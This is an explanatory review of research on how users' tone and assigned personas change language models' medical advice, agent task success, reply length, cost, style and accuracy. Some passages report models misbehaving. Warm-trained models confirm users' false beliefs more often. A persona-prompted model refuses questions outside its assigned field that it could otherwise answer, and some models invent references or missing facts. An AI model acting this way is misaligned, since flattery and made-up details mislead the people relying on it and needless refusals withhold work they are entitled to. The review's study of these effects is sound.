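A change in a model's advice matters more when the user is ill. *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) used 61 synthetic cancer cases and 147 health questions from Reddit. A small Llama 3 model rewrote the patients' messages in a "colorful" style, which adds exclamations and words such as "really", and an "uncertain" style, which adds hedges such as "maybe". A message about a rash on the arms and legs began "Oh god" in the colorful style and "I think" in the uncertain one. Colorful wording is emotional as well as colloquial, so it only partly overlaps with informality.

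GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and the medical model Palmyra-Med answered as physicians. The researchers recorded whether each reply advised the patient to manage the problem at home, see a clinician or get further resources, such as a test. Because advice can change when a model answers the same message twice, they subtracted the changes that came from repetition alone.

Colorful wording changed the advice about managing at home in an extra 12.9% of cases, and uncertain wording in an extra 9.8%. For advice on whether to see a clinician, the figures were 5.4% and 1.8%. Some of the changes were dangerous because models wrongly switched to recommending home care. The rate of these errors rose by 5.9 percentage points with colorful wording and by 4.6 points with all-lowercase typing, a common habit in casual messages.

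These figures do not show that emotional patients always get less care. Overall accuracy did not change, which suggests the models made fewer mistakes of the opposite kind. Gourabathina and colleagues do not claim that any given style reliably shifts advice in one direction. In another test, at temperature zero, colorful wording affected the home-care advice less than uncertain wording did. That test is hard to interpret because the text relies on a baseline of 0%, while the table lists 24%.

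The paper also reports that diagnostic accuracy fell by about seven points in simulated conversations. For these, the researchers tested changes such as typos, extra spaces and swapped genders, but left out emotional and hesitant language because clinicians had written the cases.

Style can also carry medical information. "I think I've developed a rash" expresses doubt about the symptom, and a doctor might reasonably respond to that doubt. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) therefore tested both models and clinicians on cases written in different styles. The models changed their treatment recommendations more than the clinicians did, so not all of the models' sensitivity to style reflects sound medical judgment.

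### People write more casually to chatbots

Casual wording is common in real use. *Mind the Gap* (Zhang and Yu, 2025) compared customers' messages to human agents with their messages to chatbots. A model judge scored the messages to humans 14.5% higher for politeness and formality, rated on a single scale, and 5.3% higher for grammar. Scores for clarity and informativeness did not differ significantly.

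A model trained on messages to human agents may therefore have to handle a style that was rare in its training data. Zhang and Yu tested this on intent detection, which means working out from a customer's first message what kind of help they want. They started with 13,000 messages to human agents and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write a terse and an elaborate version of each. A polite request for help with a trip to Paris became "paris next month. flights hotels?" in the terse version. They then trained Mistral-7B on different sets of messages and tested it on 1,357 real messages to chatbots.

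| Training messages | Relative change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Originals only | baseline |
| Terse versions only | -2.6% |
| Elaborate versions only | -1.8% |
| All three together | +2.9% |

Training on varied styles helped, but training on a single artificial style did not, even when that style resembled how people write to chatbots. The varied set was also about three times as large as the others, so separating the effect of variety from that of quantity would have required a varied set the same size as the others.

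They also tried leaving the model unchanged and instead rewriting casual messages in a more formal style before the model read them. This lowered accuracy by 1.9%, possibly because the rewriting removed useful cues. In *TEMPER*, by contrast, neutral rewriting restored accuracy on emotional mathematics problems, but those problems were originally neutral, so the rewriting mostly undid an earlier change. For a company whose customers write tersely, the customer service result is the better guide, though it comes from one task and one fairly small model.

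### Impatient and casual users of AI agents

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as searching websites, filling in forms and sending messages, so an awkwardly worded request could cause a mistake early on. The most recent evidence is from *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 74 browser tasks. Another model played the users and worded each task as an expert, an older adult, a young adult or a busy person with a deadline might.

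With the original instructions, the agents met 68.9% of the tasks' requirements on average. The average fell to 50.4% for experts, 44.5% for users with a deadline, 41.4% for young adults and 40.2% for older adults. All nine models did worse with every group than with the original instructions.

Tone is unlikely to be the main reason, because the simulated users also left out some requirements and added others. Of the cases that lost points, 17% did so only because the user never mentioned a requirement. In another 11%, the user asked the agent to stop before the last step, for instance so the user could review a draft, and the scoring program counted the agent's compliance as a failure. In 60%, the agent acted on what the user had said and still got something wrong. Wording may have contributed to those failures, but the experiment can't separate its effect from that of the changes in content.

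An older test, *ECom-Bench* (2025), varied the users' manner more systematically. GPT-4o handled 20 customer service tasks for simulated shoppers who were calm or angry, patient or impatient, and either clear and professional or vague and colloquial. The table shows GPT-4o's success rate on a single attempt.

| Shopper | Calm | Angry |
|---|---|---|
| Patient, clear and professional | 58.3% | 55.0% |
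| Impatient, clear and professional | 48.1% | 46.6% |
| Patient, vague and colloquial | 45.0% | 45.0% |
| Impatient, vague and colloquial | 45.0% | 40.0% |

Anger lowered success by about 2 points on average, impatience by 6 and vague, colloquial language by 8. The 8-point drop is weak evidence about casual language, because a vague request is hard to fulfill whether it is formal or casual. The researchers chose the 20 tasks because the shopper's manner strongly affected them, so the effects on typical tasks are probably smaller.

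How an agent responds to impatience may matter as much as the impatience itself. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) tested agents with simulated users who became frustrated when the agent failed or took too long. This frustration hurt performance less than other difficult behavior, such as asking for services the agent could not provide, and GPT-4.1-mini did as well as it did with cooperative users. Performance dropped more for models that apologized more often.

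None of these tests compares a friendly user with a neutral one, and the simulated users don't behave much like real people. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) found that simulated users were always polite and mostly formal, while real users were usually neutral and used spoken and formal styles about equally. An experiment with 451 people, which Li and colleagues cite, also found that simulated users were wordier, more polite, and more likely to give all the details at the start. An agent's score with simulated users may therefore overstate how well it would handle short, blunt requests.

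The result can also depend on which model plays the user. Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?*, measured how often simulated users treated an assistant as having thoughts or feelings. Making the users anxious about close relationships raised this rate by 2 to 24 percentage points, depending on the model playing them. The study did not measure task success, but a test of impatient or casual users that relies on one simulator could also produce results specific to that model.

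## How does the tone of a prompt change the length, cost and style of the reply?

Tone can change the length of a reply considerably even when it barely affects accuracy. In one test, average length varied by 13% to 44% across seven tones. The rude prompts that seem to save money usually also tell the model to be brief, and that instruction probably accounts for most of the saving. Without it, rude prompts sometimes get longer replies. Models pick up some of the user's wording and friendliness in conversation, but much less when they draft emails and letters.

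### Length varied more than accuracy

*Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Dobariya, July 2026) gives the most detailed figures on length. The experiment tested four models with seven prefixes of similar length (18 to 25 words) and a system prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. The researchers switched off hidden reasoning in the two Gemini models, so those token counts cover only visible text. GPT-5-nano's counts probably include reasoning that the user pays for but doesn't see.

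Accuracy varied by only 0.8 to 3.0 points between prompt tones, but average reply length varied by 13% for GPT-5-nano, 23% for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 44% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. These percentages are shares of the longest average and would be larger if measured from the shortest. Flash Lite's replies averaged 1,222 tokens for one prompt tone and 2,195 for another, so the longer ones cost 80% more to generate.

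In the May 2026 test, accuracy varied much more, by 11 points for GPT-5-nano and 12 for Flash Lite, but the answer format, prefixes and settings have all changed since then. To find out which change reduced the spread, the researchers would have to run the new prefixes with one-letter answers, or the old prefixes with step-by-step answers.

### Rude prompts that also ask for brevity

The prefixes differ in their instructions as well as their tone. The rude one includes an instruction not to "give any extra text", and the very rude one includes a demand for an answer "without any useless commentary". Even the neutral one includes a request for "the single letter corresponding to the correct option". The polite and flattering prefixes contain no such limits. One of them includes a request to evaluate the question "carefully", which could make the reply longer.

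The table gives the average number of output tokens. OpenAI and Google divide text into tokens differently, so the figures are best compared within a column.

| Prefix | Request about length or effort | GPT-4o | GPT-5-nano | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | None | 291 | 1,373 | 928 | 1,943 |
| Very polite | None | 286 | 1,379 | 895 | 1,979 |
| Polite | Evaluate carefully | 277 | 1,366 | 939 | 2,195 |
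| Neutral | Single letter | 270 | 1,216 | 800 | 1,222 |
| Rude | No extra text, answer immediately | 223 | 1,199 | 725 | 1,652 |
| Very rude | No commentary, answer right now | 261 | 1,278 | 798 | 1,822 |
| Threatening | Answer instantly | 261 | 1,234 | 942 | 1,605 |

On all four models, the neutral, rude and very rude prefixes each produced shorter replies than any of the polite or flattering ones. An instruction to be brief would have this effect whatever its tone, and it explains the figures better than rudeness does. The very rude prefix is more insulting than the rude one, yet its replies were 7% to 17% longer on every model. On Flash Lite, the neutral prefix produced replies 26% shorter than the rude one did.

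The requests for brevity also conflict with the system prompt, which asks for step-by-step reasoning, so a shorter reply to the rude prefix may be a compromise between the two instructions. Kumar and Dobariya checked their tones with an automatic sentiment score that runs from -1 (negative) to +1 (positive). The rude and very rude prefixes scored -0.09 and -0.10, barely below the neutral prefix's 0. They acknowledge that this score does not fully validate the politeness of the prompts.

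They also looked at how Flash Lite's replies to the rude prefix went wrong. The model answered 25 questions correctly with the neutral prefix but incorrectly with the rude one, and the overall scores imply that the reverse happened on about eight. One question asks how to aim a cannon on a moving truck for maximum range. After the rude prefix, the model applied the textbook rule for a stationary cannon and chose 45°, using 435 tokens. After the neutral prefix, it accounted for the truck's speed and chose the correct answer, 49°, but used 10,358 tokens. That reply alone adds 18 tokens to the neutral average.

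Kumar and Dobariya attribute most of the 25 errors to shortcuts in reasoning. This may be right for the cannon example, but Flash Lite's replies were on average 35% longer with the rude prefix than with the neutral one, so a general lack of reasoning can't explain the errors. At least one error is also debatable, because a business ethics question was missing the numbered statements its answer options referred to. With the rude prefix, the model replied that it could not determine the answer, which counted as wrong, but with the neutral prefix it made up plausible statements and picked the option marked as correct.

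### Separating rudeness from brevity

*Does Being Rude to AI Work?* (Bennett, 2026) compared polite, neutral and hostile prompts on six models. Much of the apparent saving from rude prompts disappeared once Bennett separated tone from instructions to keep answers short. Arize, which sells tools for testing AI applications, published the experiment on its blog in October 2026. It is not a scholarly study, but its result fits the pattern in Kumar and Dobariya's figures.

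Another informal test also suggests that pressure to be brief shortens replies. *Does it matter if you're polite to Claude?*, an undated blog post, reports on 500 requests sent to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each request presented one of five coding and research tasks in one of seven tones. The "rude" version, which said "No explanations, no disclaimers, no fluff", shortened replies by 25% to 30% compared with the neutral version. A message that mentioned an urgent deadline but wasn't rude had a similar effect.

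The "hostile" version included a complaint that the model's last answer was useless, but no request for a short reply. Sonnet's replies to it were 17% shorter than to the neutral version, while Opus's were 30% longer. The Opus figure is doubtful because it conflicts with the post's claim that friendly prompts drew the longest replies from both models, only 10% to 20% longer than neutral. Every reply in the test was correct, so the tasks were too easy to show whether the shorter replies left out anything important.

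The best scholarly evidence that terse and rude users get different replies comes from simulated conversations about cooking. Elsweiler, Elsweiler and Ziegner (2026), in *Cooking Up Politeness in Human-AI Information Seeking Dialogue*, began with 30 chats between people and a recipe assistant that a human secretly operated. The researchers sorted participants into four groups by how they made requests, thanked the assistant and reacted to its answers. More than half (16 people) were terse and efficient, sending messages such as "next". None were rude, so the researchers invented a rude profile with insults, criticism and brusque commands.

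A language model then played each kind of user in 18,000 conversations with three small models. Two linguists read a sample from a trial run and identified the intended profile 92% and 96% of the time. The table shows the average number of words the assistant wrote per recipe step.

| Simulated user | Typical behavior | DeepSeek 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terse | Short commands, few questions | 43 | 43 | 30 |
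| Polite and engaged | Thanks, "please", softened requests | 50 | 53 | 38 |
| Rude | Insults, criticism, blunt commands | 66 | 63 | 44 |
| Very polite | Frequent thanks and praise | 70 | 68 | 53 |
| Engagement-seeking | Many questions, some thanks | 77 | 70 | 58 |

Terse users got the shortest replies from every model. Rude users got replies about 50% longer than terse users did, and 16% to 32% longer than polite and engaged users did. The paper's results table shows this second difference for all three models, although it contradicts a summary line in the paper that rude users typically got shorter replies than polite and engaged ones.

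Elsweiler and colleagues also had a model count the separate facts in the replies. Rude users received longer replies than polite and engaged users but about the same number of facts, which meant 21% to 33% fewer facts per watt-hour of energy the models used. Engagement-seeking users received 63% to 89% more words than terse users but only 21% to 38% more facts.

These simulated users differ in more than tone. They could ask up to two questions about each recipe step, and more questions produce more text. The experiment therefore can't show how much an insult or a "thank you" adds to a single answer. It does show that rudeness and terseness can have different effects.

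### Does "please" make replies longer?

Ordinary courtesy seems to have a small effect on length, and its direction is unclear. The largest test, in *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption* (Alavi, Nozari and Luangrath, 2025), used real ChatGPT requests from a public collection called WildChat. GPT-4 Turbo labeled each prompt as polite or non-polite and then rewrote it the other way. For example, "Write a critique of the Hundred cricket format" became "Could you please write a critique of the Hundred cricket format?" The researchers kept 15,961 pairs of prompts that differed by at most five tokens. The non-polite versions were plain requests and mostly not rude, and the rewriting did not add requests for short replies.

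GPT-4 Turbo's replies averaged 483 tokens for the polite prompts and 496 for the non-polite ones, a difference of 2.5%. The paper's main estimate is slightly larger, at 14.4 tokens (standard error 3.3), because it adjusts for prompt length. Polite prompts were two tokens longer on average, and longer prompts tended to get longer replies. The effect was similar for prompts that included "please" and those that were polite in other ways, such as starting with "could you".

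The shorter replies do not seem to have been worse. In an online survey, 401 people each saw one prompt with its reply and rated the reply's quality from 1 to 7. The average was 5.26 for polite prompts and 5.37 for non-polite ones, not a significant difference. However, the survey covered only 20 pairs and left out technical topics, where a missing detail might matter more.

A polite prompt saves a single user a negligible amount, less than two hundredths of a cent at the price Alavi and colleagues use, $12 per million output tokens. They calculate that non-polite prompts could be worth up to $11 million a month to OpenAI. That figure is the difference between all prompts being non-polite and all being polite, assuming 2.2 billion requests a day, all billed at this price.

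Other tests found that courtesy lengthens replies. In the blogger's experiment with Claude, polite and friendly prompts made replies 10% to 20% longer. Elsweiler and colleagues also cite *Should We Respect LLMs?* as evidence that polite prompts tend to get longer replies. The models and wording differ between these tests, and a greeting such as "Hope you're doing well" invites small talk in a way that "please" does not. Adding or removing "please" is therefore not a reliable way to control costs.

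Asking for a particular length affects the length of the reply much more than politeness does. Alavi and colleagues asked a model to describe "earthing" in 100, 150, 200, 250 and 300 tokens, and the replies came to 118, 152, 211, 237 and 306. They present this as a failure because no reply matched the requested number exactly. Still, the longest reply was more than twice as long as the shortest, while politeness changed the length by only a few percent. This was a single question, but it suggests that users who want a short answer can get one by asking for it.

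### When models copy the user's style

People in conversation tend to adopt each other's wording and message length, a habit that linguists call convergence. Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, tested whether models do the same. They took dialogues from film scripts, radio interviews and a collection of everyday conversations, and had 16 open models write one speaker's turns after at least five turns by the original speakers. They then compared each reply with the turn just before it. For length, they used this score:

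similarity = 1 − |a − b| / (a + b)

Here a and b are the lengths of the two turns. Two turns of equal length score 1, and a 30-word reply to a 10-word message scores 0.5. To see how much similarity would arise by chance, the researchers also scored lines drawn at random from the same collection.

Testing 16 models on three collections gave 48 combinations. In 39 of them, the models' replies matched the previous turn's length significantly better than random lines did, and in 30 they matched it significantly better than the original human replies had. In 38, the models reused the other speaker's words more than people did. In 44, their use of function words, such as pronouns and articles, was closer to the previous turn's than a random line's was.

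Half the models had gone through instruction tuning, the extra training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. These generally copied less than the untuned versions, though they repeated more names from the previous turn. Chat products use instruction-tuned models, so the overall figures probably overstate how much an everyday assistant copies its user. The models also had to continue a dialogue as one of the speakers rather than answer a request. Blevins and colleagues did not directly measure warmth, politeness or formality.

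The test of Claude is closer to ordinary use and suggests that models match a friendly tone more readily than a hostile one. When the prompt began with a friendly greeting, Claude greeted the user in about half of its replies. Opus also opened one in five replies to polite prompts with a phrase such as "Happy to help", while Sonnet went straight to the answer. Neither model apologized or became hostile when a hostile prompt called its earlier answer useless. The test detected these reactions by keyword search, which can miss subtler ones.

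### Hedged requests for emails and letters

When the reply is a document for someone else, the user's style carries over less. In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) collected 427 requests from WildChat for emails, job applications and resignation letters, then used GPT-4 to rewrite each request in two styles. One was hedged and expressive, with phrases such as "maybe" and "don't you think?", warmer adjectives and "we" instead of "I". The other was direct and plain. They chose these features because linguists have found that women use the hedged and expressive ones more often.

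The table shows the formality of GPT-4's replies, scored with the F-measure. This score rises with the share of noun-like words in a text and falls with the share of verb-like ones.

| Document | Reply to hedged request | Reply to direct request | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 60.2 | 63.1 | 2.9 (p < 0.001) |
| Job application | 66.0 | 67.7 | 1.8 (p = 0.002) |
| Resignation letter | 59.7 | 61.0 | 1.3 (p = 0.24) |

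Hedged requests therefore drew less formal emails and applications. The difference for resignation letters is also significant according to the paper's text, but not according to its table of results, and there were only 27 requests for these letters. The requests themselves differed by about 15 points, so only a small part of that difference appeared in the replies.

Replies to hedged requests were also slightly easier to read. In a repeat of the experiment that also varied the name in the sign-off, GPT-4's emails were about a third of a school grade simpler, and its job applications were just under half a grade simpler. The name made no difference. Document length did not differ significantly in this repeat, although the paper's abstract describes the replies to hedged requests as shorter.

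The hedged requests contained 7 to 60 times as many politeness markers as the direct ones, but the replies did not differ significantly in politeness for any type of document. Hedging carried over weakly from request to reply. The hedged requests for emails contained nearly six more hedges than the direct ones, but the replies contained only half a hedge more. Longer requests tended to get shorter documents, the opposite of what Blevins and colleagues found in dialogue. A plausible reason is that the model follows the conventions of a document such as a cover letter more than the style of the request.

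Some of the drop in formality may come from how the model introduces the documents. In the paper's example, a direct request gets an email straight away, while a request that begins "Let's compose an email together" gets a reply that says the model would be happy to help, then gives a draft. If the scores cover the whole reply, this introduction makes it look less formal even if the email would read the same to its recipient. Scoring only the drafts would show whether the emails themselves are less formal.

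The rewriting also changed what some of the requests asked for. In one example, the original and the hedged version both ask for help with an email to a professor about a homework grade. The direct version describes the problem and says the user needs to write the email, but doesn't ask for help. Most annotators judged that 57 of the 60 rewritten requests they checked kept the original task. Annotators also found the hedged versions less realistic, rating them 3.35 out of 5 compared with 4.33 for the direct ones. People who naturally hedge a little may therefore see a smaller effect than these exaggerated prompts produced.

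### Formal prose by default

Models tend to answer in formal prose even when a question is plain and has no stated setting. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (June 2026), Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues asked five models to reason in writing and then choose between two options, such as which of two countries has "better vibes". They posed the question either with no setting or as part of a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. The study varied the task rather than the user's tone, but the task also signals what register to write in.

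When the prompt gave no setting, the models wrote formally, in a style closer to the school essays than to the Reddit posts or video scripts, and hedged their reasoning more than in any of the four settings. Clichés were most common in the news articles and the replies without a setting, and roughly half as common in the Reddit posts and video scripts. Models can therefore write much more casually when given a casual task, which probably changes their style more than a casually worded request does.

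Trhlik and colleagues argue that having no context is itself a context, with its own register and way of reasoning, which complicates the use of a "neutral" prompt as a baseline. If a friendly prompt gets a more casual reply than a neutral one, the friendly wording may have added warmth, or it may have moved the model away from its default essay style.

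## What happens when the model is told to be formal, friendly or expert?

Telling a model to act as an expert makes its replies sound more professional but rarely makes its factual answers more accurate. In the main experiment on warmth, training models to be warm raised their error rates, but researchers disagree about how much of the increase warmth itself caused. Asking for warmth in a prompt has weaker and less consistent effects, and one test suggests that a carefully written prompt can make a model less sycophantic while keeping it friendly. These effects come from explicit instructions or training and are separate from a model's tendency to copy its user's style. No experiment here varied formality alone. The closest evidence comes from expert roles, which also make the style more professional, and from comparisons of warm personas with plain or factual ones.

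### Expert roles and factual questions

Developers often begin a system prompt with a role, such as "You are a helpful assistant" or "You are a lawyer". Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all included persona prompts in their official guidance, according to *Stop Telling AI Who to Be*, the Wharton business school's summary of its own research.

In an early large test, *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) found that no role made models significantly more accurate than a prompt without one. They gave nine open models 2,410 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and tried 162 roles, including 112 occupations as well as relationships such as friend or mother. Some prompts assigned the role to the model ("You are a lawyer"), and others assigned it to the user ("You are talking to a lawyer"). Assigning it to the user worked slightly better. Most roles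 made no significant difference, and some lowered accuracy.

Zheng and colleagues also calculated how accurate the answers would be if someone could always pick the best role for each question. Accuracy would rise significantly, but with 162 roles to try, at least one is likely to produce the right answer by luck. The researchers' methods for predicting the best role in advance often did no better than choosing at random.

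A Wharton team that included the researchers who compared "Please" with "I order you" later tested six widely used models on hundreds of graduate-level questions in science, engineering and law. Each model answered every question 25 times with each prompt. Assigning the model an expert role rarely changed its accuracy. Gemini 2.0 Flash was the exception, but a benefit in one model out of six is weak evidence that other models would benefit.

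The prompt "You are a toddler" consistently lowered accuracy, while the effect of playing a layperson with no special training varied by model. Accuracy also sometimes fell when the prompt made the model an expert in one field and the question came from another. Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes refused to answer such questions because they were outside its assigned field, even though it could answer them without the role. A company that gives its assistant a narrow specialty could have the same problem when customers ask about something else. The toddler result is less worrying, because a model that answers badly as a toddler is arguably doing what the prompt asked.

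Roles can change a model's answers even when their average effect is near zero. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, compared 162 personas with 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant". The paraphrases show how much results vary when the wording changes but the role doesn't, a control that the test of "Please" lacked. Results varied more between personas than between paraphrases on all seven models and all five sets of questions. Some of those questions concerned beliefs and values, where a persona should change the answer.

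*Principled Personas* (2025) reports slightly more favorable results for expert roles, which often helped or made no difference and occasionally hurt performance. Irrelevant details in the persona, such as a name or a color, frequently lowered performance, even on the largest models. Developers who want an expert assistant therefore have little reason to include such details.

### What expert roles change in longer answers

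Expert roles have clearer effects on open-ended questions, where style and depth matter as well as correctness. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) covered 1,140 such questions and 38 expert roles. Overall quality barely changed. The replies seemed more expert and were more structured and professional in style, but they were also less readable and less direct. The roles worked best for advice in fields such as medicine and psychology. If a formal assistant behaves similarly, its answers would be tidier but harder to read.

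The most recent test found a larger negative effect. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) took real conversations in which users had given a chatbot a role, and made a version of each request without the role. They added the same explicit rules to both versions, such as a word count, a required keyword or a fixed closing phrase. A simulated user then continued each conversation for three to five turns.

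The table shows how scores changed when the role was present, in percentage points of each scale. A program checked whether replies followed the rules, and a model judge scored the other two qualities against a checklist.

| Model | Expert depth | Following explicit rules | Avoiding unsupported specifics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | +19.8 | -24.5 | -2.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +18.5 | -27.0 | -1.6 |
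| Qwen3.5-35B | +19.6 | -27.1 | +0.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | +19.3 | -28.9 | -0.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | +7.7 | -20.1 | +0.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | -0.2 | -17.0 | -1.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +10.5 | -29.3 | -1.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +1.0 | -30.1 | -0.8 |

Every model followed the rules less often when it had a role. In one example, the task was to write a short hospital guideline on heart failure without commas and with the title in a set format. When the model had the role of a cardiologist, its reply contained more expert detail but broke the rules and included a fabricated reference. Few users care about commas, but software that reads a model's output may fail if the format is wrong.

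The gain in depth was less general, as it was large for the four Qwen models but close to zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3. Ji and colleagues also conclude that roles make models add more unsupported specifics, such as invented studies or statistics. Their figures only weakly support this, because no model's score fell by more than 2.5 points and two scores rose slightly.

### Applying a persona only where it helps

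If a persona improves some tasks and harms others, a system could use it only when it helps. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) built such a system, PRISM, in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*. They first tested 12 personas, including a mathematician, a writer and a safety monitor, on six fairly small models.

Accuracy on MMLU fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with a very short expert description and 66.3% with a long one. Written answers could also get worse. One model correctly calculated without a persona that two dice have a 35 in 36 chance of totaling at least 3, but it miscounted the outcomes when given a mathematics expert persona. However, the long description of a safety monitor raised a model's refusal rate for harmful requests from 53.2% to 70.9% on one test. Scores from a model judge also rose for writing, role-play and extracting information from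 a text.

Hu and colleagues explain the pattern by how models learn. Models gain most of their factual knowledge in the first stage of training, on large amounts of text, and learn to adjust their style and refuse harmful requests in a later stage. On this view, a persona strengthens the habits learned later and interferes with recalling facts. The results fit the explanation, but the researchers did not examine the models' internal workings to confirm it.

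In PRISM, the model writes sample requests for each persona and answers each one twice, with and without the persona. It then compares the two answers, once in each order, and the persona counts as helpful only if its answer wins both times. The researchers use the winning answers to train a small add-on that reproduces the persona's behavior without the persona prompt. They also train a gate, a simple classifier that decides whether to turn on the add-on for each new request.

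The table compares three ways of running three models. The overall score, from 0 to 100, averages results from eight kinds of writing and reasoning task, four groups of MMLU subjects and three safety tests.

| Model | MMLU: no persona | MMLU: matching expert | MMLU: PRISM | Overall: no persona | Overall: matching expert | Overall: PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 71.7 | 69.0 | 71.7 | 71.8 | 72.2 | 73.5 |
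| Mistral 7B | 59.8 | 58.4 | 59.8 | 79.9 | 71.4 | 81.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.4 | 46.3 | 68.4 | 67.5 | 64.6 | 70.3 |

PRISM raised the overall score by 1.6 to 2.8 points without changing MMLU accuracy. The unchanged accuracy is unsurprising because, on the Qwen model, the gate left the add-on off for about 94% of MMLU questions. On two other models that reason at length before answering, the add-on stayed off for more than 97% of all requests, so the method changed little.

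Llama's 22-point drop with the expert prompt probably overstates how much knowledge the model lost. Its score on social science questions fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The model may have stopped answering in a format the test could score.

The benefit of expertise itself is also doubtful. On the writing and reasoning tasks, Hu and colleagues compared the matching expert's score with the average for all 12 personas. The two differed by no more than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale for all five models, and the expert scored higher for only one. Much of an expert prompt's effect may therefore come from having any persona at all.

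### Models trained to be warm

Developers can also make a model friendly by fine-tuning it, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, did this with five models, including GPT-4o. They had GPT-4o rewrite the assistant's replies in 1,617 real conversations to be warmer while keeping the facts the same. The warmer replies expressed empathy, used words such as "we", validated the user and were more informal. The experiment therefore mixes warmth with casual wording, and validating the user is already close to the sycophancy the researchers wanted to measure.

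The researchers then asked each original model and its warm version questions about general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. On average, the warm versions' error rates were higher by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The paper's summary reports increases of 10 to 30 points, well above these averages.

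The gap depended on what else the user wrote. The figures below come from several statistical analyses, so small differences between rows mean little.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| Admiration or deference toward the model | 5.2 |
| An emotion of any kind | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief about the answer | 11.0 |
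| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to confirm a user's false belief.

Ibrahim and colleagues tried to rule out other explanations for the warm models' extra errors. The warm models gave shorter replies, but adjusting for length reduced the average gap in error rate only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. Four of the five did as well as the originals on MMLU, and all five did on school mathematics, so the training had not simply damaged them. The researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and unemotional). The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below.

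Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that much of the harm comes from the fine-tuning itself. They were responding to the study's 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, which compared warm and cold training but did not test training that left the tone unchanged. They trained three models on 15,870 conversations from the same source, once with the original replies and once with warm rewrites.

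Training on the original replies lowered scores about as much as training on the warm ones. A DeepSeek model's score on school mathematics fell from 82% to 55% after training on the original replies and to 59% after training on the warm ones. A Llama model's score on questions about misconceptions fell from 74% to 65% in both cases. On the four question sets that both teams used, the warm version scored higher than the neutral one in seven of twelve comparisons, lower in four and the same in one.

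These results are hard to reconcile with those for the cold models, which lost almost nothing. Shi and colleagues used nearly ten times as many conversations, which could pull a model further from its earlier training. Their neutral data also consisted of original ChatGPT replies, while the cold data had been rewritten, which may have improved the text as well as changing its tone.

Their second experiment offers some support for the view that warmth is harmful. The researchers made two versions of a smaller set of 4,803 examples that resembled the tests more closely. In one, every reply was warm. In the other, only replies to people seeking emotional support were warm, and replies about subjects such as mathematics or medicine were direct or professional. On a test of honesty under pressure, models trained on the always-warm version scored 9 to 23 points below the untrained models. All three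 models did better with the mixed version, and one beat its untrained counterpart by 20 points. The test has only 125 items, but the comparison suggests that warmth is riskier when a model applies it to every subject.

### Models instructed to be warm

Most developers set a persona with a system prompt, because this is cheaper than training and easy to reverse. Ibrahim and colleagues used a system prompt to give warmth instructions to three models that had not been trained for warmth. Accuracy fell in some tests, but by less than after warmth training and less consistently across models and tasks. The largest losses were 14 percentage points for a Qwen model and 12 for a Llama model, both when the user stated a false belief.

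Shi and colleagues compared eight system prompts on two older models, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B. As the prompts became warmer, GPT-4o mini's score on school mathematics fell from 91.5% to 84.6%. The instructions from the warmth training study lowered its score on general knowledge questions from 73.2% to 62.0%. Both drops are larger than any change in its scores in the experiments on polite and rude users, which fits the idea that telling a model how to reply matters more than the tone of the request.

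For Llama, by contrast, the same instructions raised the mathematics score from 39.0% to 64.6% but lowered the medical reasoning score from 43.4% to 21.7%. Shi and colleagues suggest that the detailed prompt helped the model reason through the mathematics problems. It may also have changed the format of the answers, which would affect the score because the mathematics test accepts only an exact match.

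A more selective prompt avoided most of the harm on GPT-4o mini. It asked for warmth in response to emotional content and directness in response to factual content. With this prompt, the model scored within 1.1 points of its plain-prompt result in mathematics and had its best score in general knowledge. None of the eight prompts reduced sycophancy much. Even with the best one, GPT-4o mini chose the answer that matched the user's stated opinion 89% of the time, and Llama did so 77% of the time.

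### A friendly prompt with the same rules on evidence

Newer models respond better to instructions about sycophancy. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in simulated conversations of five user messages and five replies. In one example, a clearly frustrated team lead wants help with a complaint about a colleague. The team lead insists that the colleague missed a deadline on purpose but has no evidence of intent.

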